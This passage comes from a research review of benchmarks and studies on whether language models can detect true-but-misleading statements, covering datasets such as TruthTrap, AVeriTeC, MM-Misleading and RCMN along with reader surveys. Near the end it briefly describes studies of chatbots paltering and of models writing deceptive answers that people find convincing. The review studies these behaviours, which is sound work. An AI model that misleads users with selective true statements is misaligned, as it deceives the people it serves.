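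The main score is *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model rejects the rulebreaker and accepts its counterpart. A model that guesses at random gets both arguments in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that accepts every conclusion scores 0, even though it judges half of the arguments correctly.

Of the seven models, Llama-3-8B scored highest at 61%, followed by the much larger Llama-3-70B at 50%. GPT-4o scored 15% and Gemma-2-27B scored 7%, both well below chance. GPT-4o accepted every sensible conclusion, but it also accepted 85% of the rulebreakers. The researchers had checked that the models could identify which country each city is in, so a lack of geographical information does not explain these errors.

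Some prompts asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion. In formal logic they do, so the models' answers to those prompts could be considered correct. But other prompts used the less formal word "support", which gave no consistent advantage. GPT-4o's score rose to 32% when the researchers asked whether the conclusion was correct given common sense and introduced the second premise with "as a matter of fact". Its errors therefore came partly from how it understood the task, but most of them remained.

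For the human comparison, Chan and colleagues rely on three earlier experiments, with 28, 80 and 41 participants, in which people generally avoided such conclusions. They did not test people on the 25,600 arguments, so there is no human paired accuracy to compare with the models' scores.

All seven models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published scores for current ones. The closest newer evidence comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It concludes that the models respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires, a description that also fits accepting that Anne is in Stockholm. However, the researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to the same models with it.

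### What training on logic does

RULEBREAKERS also provides the most direct evidence for the warning that training a model in formal logic could make it a worse guide to what readers infer. Ozeki and colleagues could not isolate the effect of logic, but Chan and colleagues compared a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a version that had further training on problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They also tried several ways of using the older GPT-3.5.

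| System | Both halves right | Rejects rulebreakers | Accepts counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 66% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after logic training | 19% | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 51% | 91% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, thinking step by step | 65% | 72% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 with a logic solver | 31% | 33% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning in logical formulas | 10% | 10% | 91% |

Training Llama on logic made it slightly better at accepting sensible conclusions but much worse at rejecting absurd ones. Giving GPT-3.5 a solver, or having it reason in formulas, had a similar effect. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's paired accuracy, though the model also rejected fewer absurd conclusions. The damage therefore seems to come from reducing sentences to their logical form, not from reasoning itself.

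This is strong evidence about one small model and one training set, but companies train current reasoning models on a much wider mix of problems, including many in which the content matters. As in the study by Ozeki and colleagues, the models also had to judge whether a conclusion follows, not how readers would interpret it.

Studies of reasoning models outside logic have had mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models' estimates of how well players will do in various games with people's estimates and with game-theoretic answers. The estimates of OpenAI's models moved closer to both from GPT-4 to o1 and o3, but from o3 to GPT-5 they moved closer to game theory and further from people's estimates. If this pattern is general, a model's own answer becomes a worse guide to people's answers once the model is better than people at the task.

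*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from tests in which people and small models had to understand deliberately confusing computer code. The reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, while the ordinary models showed almost no such pattern. The most accurate model was not the one that best matched people.

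Reasoning training does not always make models more rational. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, but the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored slightly lower than the ordinary V3. In DRInQ, R1 and V3 scored within two percentage points of each other. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the warning. Drilling a model on formal logic can make it ignore what sentences mean, but there is no sign that reasoning training in general makes models worse at predicting people.

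### Stronger models and human mistakes

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more human-like as the models improve. The paper gives this puzzle as an example. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

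In earlier research, 60% of people said yes. But Sally could have a king even if the second option is true, so Mary may not have an ace. The researchers explain the mistake with the theory that people treat the first premise as a question and its two options as the possible answers. "Sally has a king" seems to match the first answer, so they drop the second too soon.

Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of this theory to generate 383 problems with a tempting wrong answer, and gave them to 38 models. The strongest, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate. But a larger share of their mistakes were the ones the theory predicts people will make (a correlation of 0.36), so they presumably made more of these mistakes overall. For many models, reversing the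 order of the premises reduced these mistakes, and order affects people similarly.

The correlation is modest, and models of similar strength vary a lot. The comparison also uses the theory in place of people's answers, since the 60% figure comes from a single puzzle and not from the 383 problems. Even so, the result counts against the idea that stronger models reason less like people. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) adds some support from a different task, in which people and models learn a logical rule from examples. Language models predicted people's progress at least as well as existing theories based on formal logic, although the models did poorly with rules that involve "all" or "there is".

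This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model to predict readers' mistakes, but a model that makes the same mistake as readers will not detect it. If a news story about the card game led most people to conclude that Mary had an ace, a model that drew the same conclusion would not flag the story as misleading.

### True statements that mislead the model

A judge has to predict what readers will infer, but not accept the inference itself when the evidence does not support it. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can avoid accepting such inferences. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, each with a true but misleading hint. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, which is true, but she was his second wife.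 His first wife came from Switzerland.

Adding the hints lowered accuracy by 25% on average across nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Models chose the answer that the hint suggested up to 77% of the time, even though they often could not confirm that the hint was true. Given the English hints separately, the models called only 45% of them true on average and were uncertain about 42%.

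The 25% does not show how often ordinary true statements mislead models, because the hints were unusually misleading. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted the questions, and human annotators then replaced any hint that was too weak. For a question about which province grows the most saffron, for example, they replaced a vague remark about a large province with the fact that saffron originated in a particular county there.

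The prompt also introduced each hint with "Here is a piece of information." By Grice's maxim of Relation, a cooperative person who says this before a question about someone's first wife is talking about her. Many people who didn't know the answer would probably choose Germany as well. In that sense, a model that is misled by the hint reads it much as a person would, and this sensitivity makes the model useful for predicting how readers will interpret a statement but also easy to mislead.

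Suppose a profile of Jamalzadeh mentions only the marriage of 1931, and a judge has to decide whether this will mislead readers about the first wife. There are two ways for the judge to wrongly pass it:

- It predicts that readers will think the first wife was German, but believes this itself, so it sees no error.
- It knows that the first wife was Swiss, but considers the 1931 marriage irrelevant and doesn't expect anyone to be confused by it.

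The first judge needs better evidence or more resistance to suggestion, while the second needs a better understanding of readers. A judge's verdict alone would not show which problem it has. To find out, researchers could ask each model two questions about every TruthTrap item: what the right answer is, and what most readers would answer after seeing the hint. They would also need to test the items on readers to check the second answer.

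Evidence should help with the first problem. Shafiei and colleagues also wrote a correct explanation for each question, such as the fact that Jamalzadeh married a Swiss student named Josephine in 1914. In their example, every model given this explanation without the hint answered correctly. A fact-checker with a good knowledge base would have both such a fact and the misleading statement. The researchers report that models had most trouble when the hint and the explanation overlapped, for example by mentioning the same person or institution. Misleading statements often overlap with the evidence because they are about the same events.

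Longer reasoning helps only a little. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than ordinary ones when a question took something for granted. But they were less likely to give a neutral answer, which made them less accurate on claims that were partly true and partly false. When they checked a claim, they tended to recall evidence in its favour and build on it. A judge that reasoned this way about a half-truth would find plenty of support for it and might not look for what it leaves out.

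### Mistaking accuracy for honesty

A judge can also go wrong if a user asks whether the writer is being honest. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, researchers collected arguments in German and English from people who also reported what they believed. They counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted its author's beliefs, whether or not it was accurate. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, but writes that the Earth goes round the Sun to seem well informed, is deceptive by this definition.

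Models told the deceptive arguments from the sincere ones with accuracy close to chance, although some of the same models did well on older collections of deceptive texts. The researchers suspect that those models had picked up quirks in how people gathered the older texts. The supposed signs of lying, such as vague wording and avoiding "I", had almost no connection with whether an author was sincere.

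The models called most arguments truthful, including most of the deceptive ones, often because the facts in them were correct. Larger models did this too. A small change to the prompt, asking the models to think step by step, reversed the bias and led them to call too many honest arguments deceptive.

These results do not show that models fail to recognise misleading statements. A writer who insincerely argues that the Earth goes round the Sun leaves readers with a true belief, so a judge of misleading statements should pass the argument. But a judge that treats accurate facts as proof of honesty would wrongly pass Mary's true reply that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. The judge can avoid this mistake by asking what her boyfriend will conclude and whether that conclusion is true.

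## Building labelled data on misleading statements

To score a judge, researchers need statements already labelled as misleading or harmless, and these labels are hard to get. For example, to label the claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, an annotator has to know that the government will supply the gadgets, then imagine what a householder who doesn't know this would conclude. The annotator can look up the census rules but has no record of what householders actually concluded from the claim.

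Most collections start from the work of fact-checkers, who mainly examine claims that someone already suspects. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. It includes every claim from its source and period that fact-checkers had rated as true, yet the evidence supported only about 27% of the final set and refuted about 58%.

### PolitiFact's "half true"

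Reusing existing labels takes the least work. PolitiFact, for example, rates claims on a six-point scale. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) summarised the scale for the models it tested, describing a "half true" statement as partially accurate but leaving out important details, and a "mostly true" one as accurate but needing clarification or additional information. An accurate but misleading claim could plausibly get either rating, and "half true" also covers claims that are partly false.

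One example in *Beware of deception* is a television advert claiming that the Florida politician Rick Scott cut education to pay for tax breaks for big, well-connected corporations. PolitiFact rated it half true, because many other kinds of business also benefited and it was unclear whether the tax cuts had anything to do with the education cuts. But the advert states both disputed points outright, so readers don't have to infer them. A model could learn to recognise such claims without learning anything about implicature. *Beware of deception* makes the category even broader by adding claims rated "barely true", which PolitiFact now calls "mostly false".

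Scores on these labels depend heavily on what evidence the model sees. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, on about 6,100 claims. Standard models that saw only the claim and who made it had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 across the six ratings. Reasoning models did only slightly better. When models were given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to find the right summary and copy the rating.

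The classifier in *Beware of deception* reached an F1 score of 0.82 with similar help from one or two sentences of the fact-checkers' justification. For the Rick Scott advert, those sentences begin "However, the ad exaggerates".

In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) measured how much fact-checkers' commentary in the evidence helps models judge claims. Their annotators went through the evidence for about 3,000 PolitiFact claims and deleted this commentary, including remarks that a claim left out part of the information. A model judging a half-truth has to work out that omission for itself. Without the commentary, the macro-F1 of the small model Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.59 to 0.20, and that of Mistral-7B fell from 0.37 to 0.26. Deleting the commentary took the annotators 20 to 25 minutes per claim, or at least 1,000 hours in total.

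### The cherry-picking class in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC's annotators could label a claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label sounds closer to what a judge needs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues intended it for claims on which sources disagree and for technically true claims that mislead by leaving out important context.

These are different problems, because sources may disagree about a claim that misleads nobody, and a misleading claim may have no evidence against it. The census claim is an example of the second, since every source would confirm that the gadgets are mandatory. The label became even less suitable in a later competition. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) includes a form for human evaluators that defines the label as claims with both supporting and refuting evidence, and doesn't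 mention omissions. An evaluator who followed the form would mark the census claim as supported.

The class is also small, at 6% to 8% of claims. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes an entry to the competition, reports F1 scores close to zero on this class for several versions of the system. The team then trained a separate classifier for it, but the classifier failed to learn the task from so few examples.

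Newer models do better but still often pick a side. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims from this class together with the evidence AVeriTeC's annotators had collected. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The models wrongly answered "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims, even though the prompt described the conflicting label in detail and gave three examples of it. The error rate was 59% to 64% when the prompt only briefly explained the four labels.

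The models had often detected that the evidence conflicted. When Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra in a separate conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, it answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side. A judge's final label can therefore omit a conflict that the model can detect.

However, some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators relabel 100 claims, and the two groups agreed on about 71% of them (kappa 0.619). Only six or seven of the 100 would have been in the cherry-picking class, too few to show whether annotators can recognise it. Xu had two reviewers decide whether each of 20 claims should keep a conflicting verdict. One would have kept it for three claims and the other for two, with none in common. They agreed only on the 15 claims that neither would have kept, and this 75% agreement is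 less than the 78% expected by chance (kappa −0.14). Twenty claims are too few to show that labels across the whole class are unreliable, but Xu concludes that no human check has yet confirmed the error rates.

### MM-Misleading

Two datasets from 2026 label misleadingness directly. Li and colleagues tested OMGuard on one of them, MM-Misleading, which contains 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and an image. The researchers took the previews from VisualNews, a collection of news stories and photographs, and selected ten topics such as politics, crime and the environment. They removed simple descriptive items and kept previews that would make a reader ask what happened, why, or what comes next.

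A language model then labelled each preview using the same method as OMGuard. It played one reader who saw only the headline and image and another who read the article, and compared their interpretations. The preview counted as misleading if the article would significantly correct, restrict or overturn the first reader's impression, but not if it would only add detail.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the previews independently. They agreed on just over 84%, and the researchers discarded the rest. The final set is half misleading and half harmless, with 5,000 previews for training and 1,000 for testing.

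One headline reads "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". The simulated reader interpreted this as soldiers keeping order, but the article was about a failed coup by part of the military, so the headline is a convincing example of a true statement that misleads. Another headline says that Bernie Sanders was campaigning in Columbia, South Carolina, on Monday. The benchmark labels it misleading because the article is about anger at Wall Street in both parties. The headline omits that subject, but a reader would believe only that Sanders had campaigned in Columbia, which the article doesn't contradict. Li and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the misleading previews to missing background or conditions, a category that could include both headlines that create a false belief and headlines that only omit the main subject.

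Three people checked the labels on all 1,000 test previews and agreed with them 94% of the time. Their agreement with one another was also high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.81. But they saw the article, the model's two interpretations and its verdict before deciding whether their own judgement matched. This probably raised the agreement, since it's easier to accept a reasonable explanation than to reach the same conclusion independently. One annotator, who had connected the photograph with a coup from the start, still disagreed about the Taksim Square headline, which shows that the label depends on what a reader already knows.

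The table gives results for some of the models that Li and colleagues tested.

| Model | Accuracy | Misleading previews caught | Harmless previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning | 70% | 79% | 40% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 72% | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 79% | 76% | 19% |
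| OMGuard (8B, trained on the benchmark) | 86% | 88% | 16% |

The small Qwen model caught more misleading previews when it reasoned, while the large one raised more false alarms without catching more. Li and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to overthinking. They may be right, but a false alarm here means only that the model disagreed with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody tested whether the flagged previews misled readers.

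### RCMN

Yi built RCMN from Fact-Check Insights, a collection of 260,863 fact-checks by 1,007 organisations. Those organisations used 24,869 different rating labels, and only 7% of the records were in English. Yi therefore ignored the ratings and used the fact-checkers' articles as evidence for new labels. The final 2,216 messages date from 2019 to 2025, and PolitiFact checked almost half of them. Yi's annotation process had six stages:

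1. **Collecting evidence.** The full fact-checking article provides the main evidence about the message and its context.
2. **Finding the source.** Annotators consult the original post, video or advert if it is available.
3. **Extracting evidence.** GPT-5.6 Sol pulls out and organises the relevant evidence, and people check it against the sources.
4. **Drafting labels.** A model proposes the labels and writes out what the evidence would justify a reader in believing.
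5. **Checking by people.** Annotators compare each proposed label with the evidence and correct mistakes.
6. **Settling disputes.** A human adjudicator decides the difficult cases.

The labels cover how each message misleads, how readers are likely to interpret it, which interpretation the evidence warrants, how emotionally intense it is and what its intent appears to be. Among the messages with an identified mechanism, 25% misled through unsupported inference, 23% through exaggeration, 18% through omission, 16% through fabrication, 11% through false context and 8% through misattribution. The dataset doesn't separate true messages from false ones, but the 870 messages labelled as unsupported inference or omission are the most likely to contain true statements that mislead.

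The next table gives the results for the five models that Yi tested without the fact-checkers' evidence. The last three columns show macro-F1 for the mechanism, F1 for the option "not misleading", and macro-F1 for intent.

| Model | Reader interpretation fully matches reference | Mechanism | "Not misleading" | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
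| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The low mechanism scores are partly due to the missing evidence. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65 for exaggeration, which often shows in the wording, but 0.46 for omission, where the relevant information is by definition absent from the message.

The categories also overlap. Yi's example of accurate poverty figures under Trump and Biden both omits the pandemic and encourages an unsupported inference about whose policies were responsible. A model that chose the mechanism not given in the label would lose credit for a reasonable answer. People might disagree about such cases too. Annotators checked 774 messages a second time and 323 a third time, but Yi doesn't report how often they agreed, so it is unclear how high a score the models could reach.

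### Models that help write the answer key

GPT-5.6 Sol helped to build RCMN and was then tested on it. Its results suggest that this gave it an advantage on some labels. It scored 0.97 for recognising persuasive intent and 0.96 for "distortive" intent, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0.50 and 0.82. Its interpretations were also the closest in wording to the reference interpretations, scoring 0.39 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, against 0.23 for Claude Fable 5. However, Claude Fable 5 matched the meaning of the references more often.

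GPT-5.6 Sol had no such advantage in identifying mechanisms. Annotators may have corrected more of the draft labels for mechanisms than for intent, because a fact-checking article can show that a quotation is fake but seldom shows what its author intended. Or GPT-5.6 Sol may have given different answers once it no longer had the evidence. Researchers could test whether drafting the labels gives a model an advantage by having another company's model draft labels for the same messages and checking whether that model then takes the lead on intent.

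Another problem with the intent labels is that distortive intent is defined in almost the same way as misleadingness. Yi defines distortive communication as steering readers towards an interpretation that the evidence doesn't adequately support. Yi reports that 73% of misleading messages and none of the harmless ones were distortive, and suggests that distortive intent may be a strong sign of a misleading message. But the similar definitions alone would produce much of this pattern.

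MM-Misleading does not test the models that wrote its labels, but it does test OMGuard, which was trained on 5,000 labels from the same process. OMGuard's 86% accuracy therefore measures how well it learned to agree with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both models tend to mislabel a change of subject as a misleading omission, as the Sanders example suggests, OMGuard would score higher by reproducing that error. Keeping only the items on which the two models agree removes errors that only one makes, but not errors that they share.

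Filtering by agreement also makes a test easier. Suppose a judge is right about 86% of the previews on which the two models agreed, and no better than chance on the 16% that the researchers discarded. Its accuracy on all the previews would be about 80%. A model may have misread some of the discarded previews. Others may mislead about half of their readers, and the choice of threshold matters most for those. AVeriTeC has a milder version of the same problem, because it discarded any claim on which annotators still disagreed after a second attempt. A better test would keep the disputed items and report results for them separately.

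### Too few harmless statements

Only 63 of the 2,216 messages in RCMN are labelled "not misleading". A model that gave every message this label would have an F1 score of 0.055 for the label, slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B achieved.

Low scores on such a rare label don't necessarily mean that a model is bad at recognising harmless messages. Suppose a judge correctly passes 50 of the 63 harmless messages and wrongly passes 5% of the others, or about 108. Its F1 score for "not misleading" would be 0.45. With the same error rates on a set that was half harmless, it would be 0.86. Having only 63 harmless messages also makes any estimate imprecise. If a model passed half of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

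Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's tendency to flag true claims as misleading. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) describes a GPT-based classifier that scores how misleading posts are. It flagged 92% of 1,958 claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but passed only 52% of 201 claims rated true or mostly true. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 89%, below the 91% it would have reached by flagging every claim. Some of its flags on the true or mostly true claims may have been justified, since a "mostly true" claim can still mislead, but truth ratings can't show which.

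The few harmless messages in RCMN are also unusual, because each was suspicious enough for a fact-checker to investigate. A newspaper that used a judge would mostly give it ordinary sentences about weather, football and council meetings. A useful test would include a random sample of such sentences. Researchers would have to check these too, since some would be misleading, but they would spend most of that effort confirming that nothing was wrong.

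### Matched pairs

Researchers could get more harmless examples by writing each statement in two versions. For example, one could say that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for the census, and the other could add that the government will supply them. A good judge should flag only the first. Researchers could give credit only when the judge is right about both, following the scoring that Chan and colleagues used for *RULEBREAKERS*, so that a judge that flagged everything would score zero. Because the two versions share a topic and a style, the judge also couldn't succeed by learning that statements with certain politicians or angry wording are usually misleading.

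A judge trained on pairs of statements, one misleading and one with the omitted fact added, could learn that the longer version is always safe. A third version that instead adds an irrelevant fact of similar length would prevent this. For a statement about a census, that fact could be the month in which the census begins. The judge should flag this version as misleading too. Writers also need to find the omitted fact and add it without creating a new false impression, which takes about as much knowledge as writing a fact-check.

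MM-Misleading already contains material for such pairs. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the headlines of the 500 misleading test previews, adding at most three words. A rewrite succeeded if the original labelling process no longer labelled the preview misleading. About 78% of the free rewrites succeeded, but only 54% of those that had to keep the original style. Both versions succeeded for 265 previews, which became the reference set. The rest include cases where the image misleads and no headline could fix it. However, one human annotator thought that the rewritten Sanders headline, which says that he was campaigning "amid bipartisan anti-Wall Street sentiment", still misled readers about the article's subject.

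Testing a correction on real readers is stricter. In Rony's experiment, readers answered wrongly about a third of the time even after reading corrected headlines, so the harmless version in each pair needs testing as much as the misleading one.

### Labels from reader surveys

In both MM-Misleading and RCMN, annotators saw the full article or the evidence and then judged a model's account of readers, so neither measured what ordinary readers came to believe. The alternative is to ask readers directly what they believe, with a control group to account for what they already believed.

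Surveying readers is feasible for a test set. With 200 statements and 200 readers in each of two groups, researchers would need 80,000 answers. At 30 seconds an answer, that is about 670 hours of readers' time, less than the 1,000 hours or more that annotators spent cleaning the evidence for Shukla and colleagues. A training set of 5,000 statements would need two million answers and almost 17,000 hours, so surveys are better suited to testing judges than to training them. Researchers could still train a judge on labels drafted by models, as long as they tested it on labels from readers.

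The results would be more useful as rates than as yes-or-no labels. If a dataset recorded that 35% of readers drew an unsupported inference from a statement, each user could apply their own threshold for calling it misleading. Recording rates would also keep the statements that divide readers, which filtering by agreement tends to remove.

Surveys have drawbacks besides taking up readers' time. Researchers have to decide which belief to ask about, and could miss an inference they hadn't thought of. Open questions such as "What did you learn from this?" avoid this problem, but someone then has to sort thousands of written answers. The rates also apply only to the people surveyed and can become outdated. For example, far fewer people would misread the Taksim Square headline once the coup was widely known. Readers can also report only what they believe, so someone who knows the evidence still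 has to decide whether that belief is justified.

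## Comparing a model's verdicts with those of human readers

Researchers usually compare a judge with people by asking both for a verdict on the same texts. In the most informative study of this kind, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for four faults in chatbots' answers: paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. One example they give of paltering is saying that an investment fund has historically shown strong returns without mentioning its high risks. They then checked the judge in two experiments with people.

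### Whether people recognise paltering

In the first experiment, 1,200 Americans each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and said whether the chatbot's answer had one particular fault. Ten people judged each of the 30 conversations for each fault, so 300 people judged paltering.

| Fault | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge matches the majority | Judge and majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
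| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 0.21 |

People barely agreed on which answers were paltering. One likely reason is that they saw only the conversation. Some scenarios in the full collection give the chatbot information that the user doesn't have, and a reader who can't see it can't tell what the answer leaves out. The definition of paltering also refers to intent, so participants had to guess at a motive.

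*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examines conversations in which a person or a model tries to persuade someone to choose a particular answer. Both human and model raters agreed less on "misleading" than on any other category of statement (kappa 0.36, alpha 0.44). Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so even a large collection of persuasive conversations offers few examples of misleading with true statements alone.

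The judge matched the majority on 70% of conversations, which is best compared with how often a single person would. A rough calculation from the alpha of 0.11 suggests that a typical participant would match the majority of the other nine only about 60% of the time, so the judge may have been at least as good. But with 30 conversations, the margin of error on the 70% is about 16 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be sure.

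The judge matched the majority every time on conversations where at least 80% of people agreed. This is encouraging, but there were probably few such conversations. If people said "paltering" about half the time overall, about nine of the 30 conversations would reach 80% agreement at an alpha of 0.11, and about three would reach it even if everyone had tossed a coin. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% on such conversations would get all nine right 13% of the time.

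### How anchoring raises agreement

In the second experiment, 300 people read the judge's verdicts and its reasoning before saying whether they agreed. For paltering, 92% of individual answers agreed with the judge, and the majority agreed with it on all 30 conversations.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion one has already seen, probably influenced these answers. If people had judged as they did in the first experiment, the majority would have agreed with the judge on about 21 of the 30 conversations. The reasoning therefore seems to have changed the majority's view of around nine.

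Some of these changes may have been improvements, since the reasoning could have pointed out a real omission that people reading alone had missed. But people might accept any confident verdict that comes with a detailed explanation. To separate these possibilities, researchers could show a control group the opposite verdicts with equally detailed reasoning. The 92% agreement with the judge would be impressive if only 30% of the control group agreed with the opposite verdicts, but if 85% did, the judge's own verdicts would account for only seven points. Liang and colleagues tested whether agreement exceeded 80%, a common standard for reliable labels, but that test doesn't show how much agreement anchoring alone would produce.

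### Headlines that divide annotators

An earlier study, *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Rony, Haque and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a judge's score depends on how researchers handle disagreement among annotators. The study used 60 headlines with their articles. All three annotators called 18 of the headlines misleading and 23 harmless, and they split two to one on the other 19. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini then judged the same headlines and articles.

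These models are long out of date, but their answers can be scored under three different rules for turning three opinions into one label.

| A headline counts as misleading if | Misleading headlines | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct | Gemini correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one annotator says so | 37 | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| at least two annotators say so | 27 | 47% | 80% | 63% |
| all three annotators say so | 18 | 35% | 85% | 72% |

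GPT-3.5 called 55 of the 60 headlines misleading. It scores higher than Gemini under the loosest of the three rules and 37 points lower under the strictest, although both models' answers stay the same. Rony and colleagues chose the loosest rule because they considered a headline misleading if it could mislead even one reader. They reported an accuracy of 88% for GPT-4, but their counts don't give this figure under any of the rules.

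GPT-4's verdicts matched the annotators' on 37 of the 41 headlines that they judged unanimously. On the 19 headlines on which the annotators disagreed, its verdicts matched the majority's 11 times, little better than guessing.

For the dissertation described earlier, Rony asked six professional journalists to rate GPT-4's and Gemini's explanations for 15 of these headlines. They scored each explanation from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Agreement among them was modest, with a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

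The journalists gave GPT-4's explanations an average correctness rating of 3.33 on both the unanimous and the divisive headlines, even though its verdicts were much less likely to match the annotators' on the divisive ones. This may be because a model can give good reasons for either verdict when a headline is a close call. High ratings for an explanation are therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

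The journalists' comments are more informative than their scores. One wrote that GPT-4 had focused on factual accuracy and had not addressed how a headline shapes what readers think. Another criticised Gemini's explanation of a headline about hackers hitting a popular video game, because it did not distinguish the game from the blockchain bridge connected to it, which the hackers had attacked.

A judge can also reach the same verdict as human readers for a different reason. All three annotators called the headline "Pandemic deaths among pregnant Americans are now 'surging'" misleading. One explained that the article reported more deaths among pregnant women but didn't show how many were directly due to COVID. Gemini also called the headline misleading, but its reason was that the headline didn't mention the Delta variant or resistance to safety measures. If only verdicts were scored, this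 would count as a success, even though Gemini missed the false impression that concerned the annotator.

### Calling a statement misleading and being misled

These studies asked people whether a text was misleading, but did not measure whether it misled them. The two can differ greatly because people who have been misled often don't know it.

Rony and colleagues discuss a headline that links hot tea to a higher risk of oesophageal cancer. According to the article, the risk comes from any very hot drink. A reader who sees only the headline and switches to equally hot coffee has been misled, but has no reason to complain about the headline. Someone who already knows the research can see that the headline is misleading and will keep letting drinks cool.

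The share of readers who call a statement misleading and the share who are misled by it can rank statements in opposite orders. Suppose 100 people read a clumsy advert, and 70 call it misleading while 10 believe what it falsely implies. Another 100 people read a subtle advert, and 5 call it misleading while 70 believe the false implication. A judge that perfectly predicted people's verdicts would flag the clumsy advert and pass the subtle one. Similarly, in Rony's experiment with 399 readers, some headlines that led most readers to a wrong answer seemed about as credible as the corrected versions.

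Researchers could show people the full facts and then ask whether the original statement was misleading. This would let misled readers notice the problem, but their answers might also reflect whether they blame the writer. Participants in the experiments by Liang and colleagues had a different difficulty, because they were judging an answer to someone else's question and had to imagine how that person would interpret it.

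Asking people what they would do comes closer to measuring whether they are misled than asking them to spot deception. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models write deceptive answers and rate how firmly they could defend each one. Annotators then compared pairs of these answers without seeing the ratings. In 78% of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer the model had rated as easier to defend. If people find such answers convincing, asking them to spot deception could miss the most harmful ones.

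### Measuring what a listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called *belief misalignment* in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. It is how much the distance between a listener's beliefs and the truth changes over a conversation, divided by the number of statements the speaker made.

Suppose a house is small and has no garage. A buyer starts out 50% sure that it is spacious and 50% sure that it has a garage, so each belief is 0.5 from the truth and the total distance is 1.0. The seller says, truthfully, that the living room is comfortable for entertaining and that parking is easy. The buyer is now 80% sure that the house is spacious and 70% sure that it has a garage. The seller's true statements have misled the buyer, raising the total distance to 1.5, and the belief misalignment is (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 2, or 0.25.

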